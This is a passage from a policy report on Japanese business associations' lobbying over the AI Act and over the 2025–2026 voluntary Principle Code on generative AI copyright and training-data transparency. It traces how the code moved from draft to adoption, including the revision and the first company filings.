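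The government has not clearly accepted either proposal. According to JANE's June comments, a government guide on civil liability published in April 2026 treated legal AI as a tool for assisting lawyers. The guide warned that providing AI legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement might be unauthorised practice of law. JANE asked the government to keep reviewing this interpretation. It is unclear whether the Justice Ministry has since revised its own guideline.

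### How far the associations coordinate

No two of the four associations are known to have issued a joint statement on the Act, its guideline or the Basic Plan, which would be the clearest evidence of coordination. Business groups do issue joint statements on other subjects. In July 2024 Doyukai made a joint proposal on tax breaks for corporate donations with a start-up association and a non-profit group, and start-ups later made a joint filing on the Principle Code. The four associations could still have coordinated privately without leaving a public document.

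Shared members give Keidanren and JEITA an easy way to exchange views. NEC is the best-documented case, because an NEC employee represented Keidanren in the study group while the company took part in JEITA's legal division. NEC also sent its own comments on the interim report, as did Fujitsu, Hitachi, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All six companies, or their Japanese arms, belong to JEITA's legal division, so the 38 organisations that commented represent fewer than 38 independent views.

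Keidanren does not always adopt its members' proposals. Its 2026 strategy leaves out NTT's call for binding laws on AI in elections and security, even though NTT's executive chairman heads Keidanren's committee on science and technology strategy.

Council seats are better evidence of access to government than of coordination between the associations. The minutes of the first meeting of the AI expert panel that the government set up under the Act, held on 19 September 2025, list Naganuma only as a representative of NEC, no longer of Keidanren. She asked for effective rules that would not overburden companies, guidelines based on international frameworks and less duplication between government documents. Keidanren would probably agree with all of this, but none of the panel's 16 members represented any of the four associations.

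Hiroaki Kitano of Sony also sits on the panel and was a leading member of the Doyukai committee that wrote the proposal on doctorates. At the first meeting he talked about robotics, scientific discovery and an economy in which work might become optional. The minutes list him under Sony, so his remarks cannot be counted as Doyukai's.

Keidanren has a more senior route through the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, the government's main economic council. Keidanren's chairman, Yoshinobu Tsutsui, signed a paper on AI and skills for the council on 27 April 2026 with Toshihiro Nagahama, Tomoko Namba and Masazumi Wakatabe. They asked for changes to schools and universities, easier movement between jobs and wider use of flexible working-hours rules. The paper does not give their affiliations. It makes no proposals on regulating AI developers or providers, so it does not show that Tsutsui used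 this route to argue about the Act.

Parallel filings are the weakest evidence of coordination. JEITA and JANE both wanted the new law to reach foreign companies, but Fujitsu, a consumer advisers' association and an anime group asked for much the same thing, and all of them were commenting on a draft that already proposed it. The anime group was hardly an ally of the technology industry, since it also wanted the people who supply training data to count as main parties in AI policy.

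## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over a copyright and transparency code for generative AI

The 2024 guidance on copyright explained what AI developers may copy, but it gave rights holders no way to find out what a developer had copied. The government addressed that problem in the voluntary Principle Code and published a draft for comment on 26 December 2025. The draft covered only generative AI, whereas a version from two weeks earlier had covered AI businesses in general.

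### The December 2025 draft

The December draft applied to developers and providers that offered generative AI to the public. Its definition of the public included any large group of known customers, so a service for business clients could fall under the code. The draft also covered foreign companies if people in Japan could use their services. It did not cover a company that built a system with one organisation's data and supplied it only to that organisation.

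For each of the code's three principles, a company that accepted the code would either comply or publish its reasons for not complying, an approach known as "comply or explain". The company would announce its acceptance on its website, notify the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat and update its statement every year. The secretariat would list the companies that filed but would not check their statements.

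Under Principle 1, a company would publish a summary of its model, its training data and its measures to protect intellectual property. The summary would cover the model's architecture and training method, the kinds of data used to train it and the names of the crawlers that collected the data. The company would also report whether it respected paywalls and robots.txt, avoided pirate sites, kept training logs and tried to prevent infringing output.

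Principle 2 was for people in legal proceedings or preparing for them. For example, an illustrator who found an AI image very similar to a drawing on her website would send the developer the page's address, explain her case and promise to use the answer only for her stated purpose. The developer would tell her whether it had crawled her site's domain or got data from that domain through others. A provider that could not answer would name the model's developer. Companies could charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this did not discourage people from asking.

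Principle 3 gave a similar right to users checking an output. A designer who generated a poster and then noticed a similar one online could submit the poster, the prompt and the URL of the other image, but would have to promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings.

The draft also allowed companies that built on open-source software to publish the details of the software licence instead if they could not obtain the required information. A closing passage suggested that the government might reward companies for their efforts through its programmes.

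### Who responded

The government's expert panel on intellectual property in the AI era, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), heard on 21 April that the consultation had drawn 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations, counting repeat filings by the same organisation. On 21 and 23 April the panel questioned JEITA, JIPA, the BSA and a group of eleven AI start-ups. It also questioned newspapers, publishers, commercial broadcasters, the record industry and CODA, which fights piracy of Japanese content abroad.

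Keidanren, Doyukai and JANE did not appear at these hearings, though JANE filed long written comments. It is unclear whether Keidanren or Doyukai filed any, because the officials who read out the main comments did not say who had submitted them. Keidanren's 2023 idea of sharing profits with rights holders would require much of the information that the code was meant to reveal, but that does not establish what Keidanren thought of the code.

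### What the business groups wanted

The business groups all supported the aim of balancing AI with intellectual property and thought the draft code covered too much, but they disagreed about how to fix it.

JEITA wanted a risk-based approach. It argued that the government should base any specific duties it needed on the AI Guidelines for Business, which already adjust a company's efforts to the risk. It feared that a comply-or-explain code would put most of the work on conscientious companies, since the others could ignore it. JEITA also reminded the panel of its mixed membership and said that its examples were only part of its case.

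JANE wanted existing company reports to count as disclosure. Listed companies already publish corporate governance reports and annual securities reports, so this would save them work and put the information where investors look. An illustrator would benefit less, because she is unlikely to search a securities report for the name of a crawler. JANE also wanted to exempt providers from duties about training data, because a company that rents a model cannot see what the developer keeps secret. This was one of its better arguments. Principles 2 and 3 allowed a provider to refer people to the developer, but Principle 1 had no such rule.

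JANE had become less supportive of robots.txt since 2024. It now stressed that websites use the file to manage things like server load, not to protect copyright, and it asked for flexibility.

JIPA was the most open to compromise. Its executive director, 上野 (2026), proposed in *生成AIプリンシプル・コード案に対するJIPA意見概要* that the code start with Principle 1, for developers only, and be extended in stages. JIPA had drafted its opinion with both content and AI companies, which probably explains its middle position. This joint drafting also made the opinion hard to apply. When panel members asked which items in Principle 1 companies could safely publish, JIPA replied that architecture and design specifications were often trade secrets and that its members had not yet agreed on a fuller list.

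The BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, wanted the government to delete Principles 2 and 3. It argued that a court can judge infringement from the output's similarity to the earlier work and from who made the output and how. The BSA also opposed any link between the code and public procurement, which it thought might conflict with Japan's trade agreements. JANE instead suggested giving companies that comply preference in procurement or a certification mark, so that they would get something in return for the cost.

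The eleven start-ups, led by the AI company ABEJA, disputed the idea that the code matched EU rules, although the draft had cited the EU's AI Act as a model. They said in a statement that Principles 2 and 3 had no equivalent in the Act, and that Principle 1 differed in purpose, audience and the companies it covered. On audience, ABEJA's lawyer explained at the hearing that EU developers give technical details to regulators and, in confidence, to companies that build on their models. The Japanese code would put such details on a public website. Only the part about training data was really the same. The start-ups preferred the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, as did JANE.

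JEITA, JIPA and the BSA also considered the draft stricter than the EU's rules in several respects. The newspapers replied that the two cannot simply be compared, because the EU's law carries penalties and the code does not. The publishers saw no reason for the two to match, since copyright law differs between countries. The start-ups were right about the content of the draft, but a company can decline a voluntary request, unlike a legal duty.

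### A service customised for each client

JEITA's best example was an assistant that many of its members might sell, built on a language model licensed from another firm. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up relevant documents before answering a question. For each client, it searches that client's own files, such as a manufacturer's repair manuals.

The draft did not make clear whether the code covered this company. If the company offers each client a separate service, each service uses only that client's data and goes only to that client, so the code does not apply. If it offers one service to many clients, it is supplying the public. It would have to publish a summary under Principle 1 and answer enquiries under Principles 2 and 3, even though it did not train the model and its clients had agreed to the use of their files.

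JEITA argued that infringement was unlikely in such cases. That is fair for the clients' files, but the underlying language model may have been trained on millions of web pages. The clients' permission does not cover those pages, so the strength of JEITA's argument depends on someone else being accountable for the model.

A panel member asked whether low-risk companies could use the code to advertise how safe their data was. JEITA answered that these companies would still have to check each statement for trade secrets and set up a system for handling enquiries. Companies could already publish such information voluntarily under the AI Guidelines for Business. JEITA added that describing how decisions were made might force some companies to change their internal rules.

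### Trade secrets and cost

JANE considered crawler names, model design and the way a service combines several models to be core know-how. The BSA gave the example of security companies, which train web filters on large numbers of addresses, including malicious ones. If such a company confirmed that an address was in its training data, the attackers behind that address would learn that the filter could recognise it, and they could move to another one.

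The start-ups also doubted that technical disclosure would help anyone. ABEJA's lawyer asked what a copyright owner would gain from learning that a model used one type of neural network rather than another. JANE agreed and said that rights holders really wanted to know whether a developer had used their works, but it also wanted companies to be free to refuse to answer.

The newspapers did not think the draft asked for too much detail, and they pointed out that a company facing real harm could explain why it was withholding information. Newspapers need the names of crawlers to block them. Another panel member noted that search engines often already publish their crawlers' names and asked how AI crawlers differed. The BSA was still consulting its members and gave no clear answer. The record industry worried that the code would have little effect if each company decided for itself what counted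 as a trade secret.

JEITA warned that the cost would lead companies to charge customers more or spend less on development. The newspapers answered that rights holders would not ask about everything, because enquiries cost them money too, and that better information might lead to licences that save both sides money. Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity, and the newspapers told the panel that gathering the evidence had taken a lot of time and staff. They suspected many other companies but could not investigate them all.

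The business groups replied that the courts already have procedures for obtaining evidence, and the start-ups noted that copyright owners around the world were suing without such a code. The publishers thought many Japanese rights holders had given up because suing was too burdensome. The broadcasters, who depend on advertising, added that AI answers keep people from visiting their websites. They supported starting with soft law but, like JEITA, feared that the burden would fall on the companies that took it seriously.

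### Whether tracing is impossible or only difficult

The BSA told the panel that tracing an output to a single web address is impossible, because a model stores statistical patterns and not the training data. One panel member asked whether it was impossible or only very difficult, as stated in a written comment. The BSA repeated that it was impossible.

This did not really answer Principle 2. The illustrator wants to know whether the developer collected data from her site, and the developer may be able to find that out from its own records without examining the model. She does not need to know which page produced the image.

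ABEJA's lawyer described those records when the panel met again on 23 April. To collect a newspaper's articles, a developer gives its crawler the address of the home page, and the crawler follows the links from there. The developer keeps its list of starting addresses, but ordinary crawlers do not automatically record every page they download. A new program could do so in future, but the developer would also have to link each address to its content and record which pages it later discarded, perhaps half of them. For past crawls without logs, the information no longer exists.

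When a member asked about whole domains, the lawyer said that a company could technically confirm whether a site was on its list. At least some developers could therefore confirm a site, though confirming a single page from an old crawl may be impossible. Even so, the list may be a trade secret, a company may receive many requests, and a start-up without legal staff may struggle to judge whether the person asking owns the work.

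JEITA rejected even this limited version. It thought any system for answering would be too expensive. It also argued that rights holders did not need one, because courts can infer from close similarity that the maker of an output relied on the earlier work. JEITA cited the 2024 copyright guidance for this, although it had objected to that part of the draft. The inference helps only people who have found a similar output. A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying articles from behind its paywall may have no such output to compare with them.

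The argument is stronger against Principle 3, because a designer who notices a close resemblance can choose another image, as the start-ups pointed out. Tamura, a panel member, also thought Principle 3 was unnecessary but saw some use for Principle 2 if companies could give fairly rough answers.

### The August 2026 revision

The revised draft that officials brought to the panel on 18 August clarifies much of JEITA's example. The company that builds the assistant is outside the code if the assistant generates its answers only from the one client's data, even if the client offers the assistant to its own customers. If the assistant also uses public web pages, the company is no longer clearly outside the code. A company that adapts a general model for a whole industry is normally covered, but it is responsible only for what it added, and the developer of the general model is responsible for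 the rest.

The revision also excludes industry-specific systems that are very unlikely to infringe anyone's rights, such as those that produce only statistics or predictions. Two panel members asked why equally harmless general-purpose systems should not be excluded too. Officials replied that a wider exclusion might let companies escape the code unfairly.

| Demand | Main supporters | Revised draft |
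|---|---|---|
| Leave out low-risk and client-specific services | JEITA, JANE | Largely met |
| Protect trade secrets and security | JANE, JIPA, BSA | Met for all three principles |
| Delete Principles 2 and 3 | BSA | Not met, but companies may show that an answer is technically impossible |
| Count existing company reports as disclosure | JANE | Not met |
| Start with Principle 1 for developers | JIPA | Not met |
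| Drop the passage on government incentives | BSA | Met |
| Remove the open-source exception | JIPA | Met, though JANE had wanted to keep it |
| Include data that RAG systems look up | Newspapers | Met in Principle 1 |
| Answer questions about particular works | Newspapers, CODA | Not met |

The last demand mattered a great deal to rights holders. CODA had wanted companies to use a web address as a clue to check whether their data included the work itself, for instance inside a video. New footnotes rule this out, so companies only have to consider whether the address or its domain was among their sources. This is close to what ABEJA's lawyer had called technically possible.

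The consultation clearly had some effect on the code, but these matches do not show that any one association changed it. The December draft had already listed its treatment of start-ups and of Principles 2 and 3 as open questions, and panel members had also asked for exclusions. Officials said they removed the open-source exception after both businesses and rights holders criticised it, and dropped the reference to the EU's AI Act after various comments on the comparison.

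Panel member Takenaka welcomed the revision for resolving JEITA's and JIPA's concerns about low-risk data and trade secrets. The revision kept the two principles that JEITA had called unacceptable. Two days later the BSA praised the narrower scope but again asked for Principles 2 and 3 to be deleted. It also complained that it was unclear what evidence would prove that an answer was technically impossible.

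Officials told the panel that cost alone would be hard to accept as proof. But the secretariat does not review filings, so a company that gave cost as its only reason would probably face criticism at most. The revision adds a request not to criticise a company immediately just because it withholds part of the information in Principle 1. JANE and JIPA had worried about unfair damage to companies that chose to explain.

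### Adoption and the first filings

The government adopted the code on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). It also published sample disclosures and English translations, as the National Diet Library noted. The panel had left the final wording to its chair, so the adopted text may differ slightly from the 18 August revision.

As of December 2026, the Principle Code is no longer a draft, but it remains soft law. The secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October, and five companies filed that day, including Google, SB Intuitions and ABEJA (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). More may have filed since.

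Google and ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders' enquiries about individual web addresses. The code's comply-or-explain approach allows this, so a company can appear on the government's list while declining the enquiries that Principle 2 was written for. JIPA had warned that companies would have little reason to volunteer information to someone preparing to sue. The newspapers had asked the government to consider legislation quickly if companies did not follow the code. In August, officials told the panel that they might have to consider legislation if experience showed a need.
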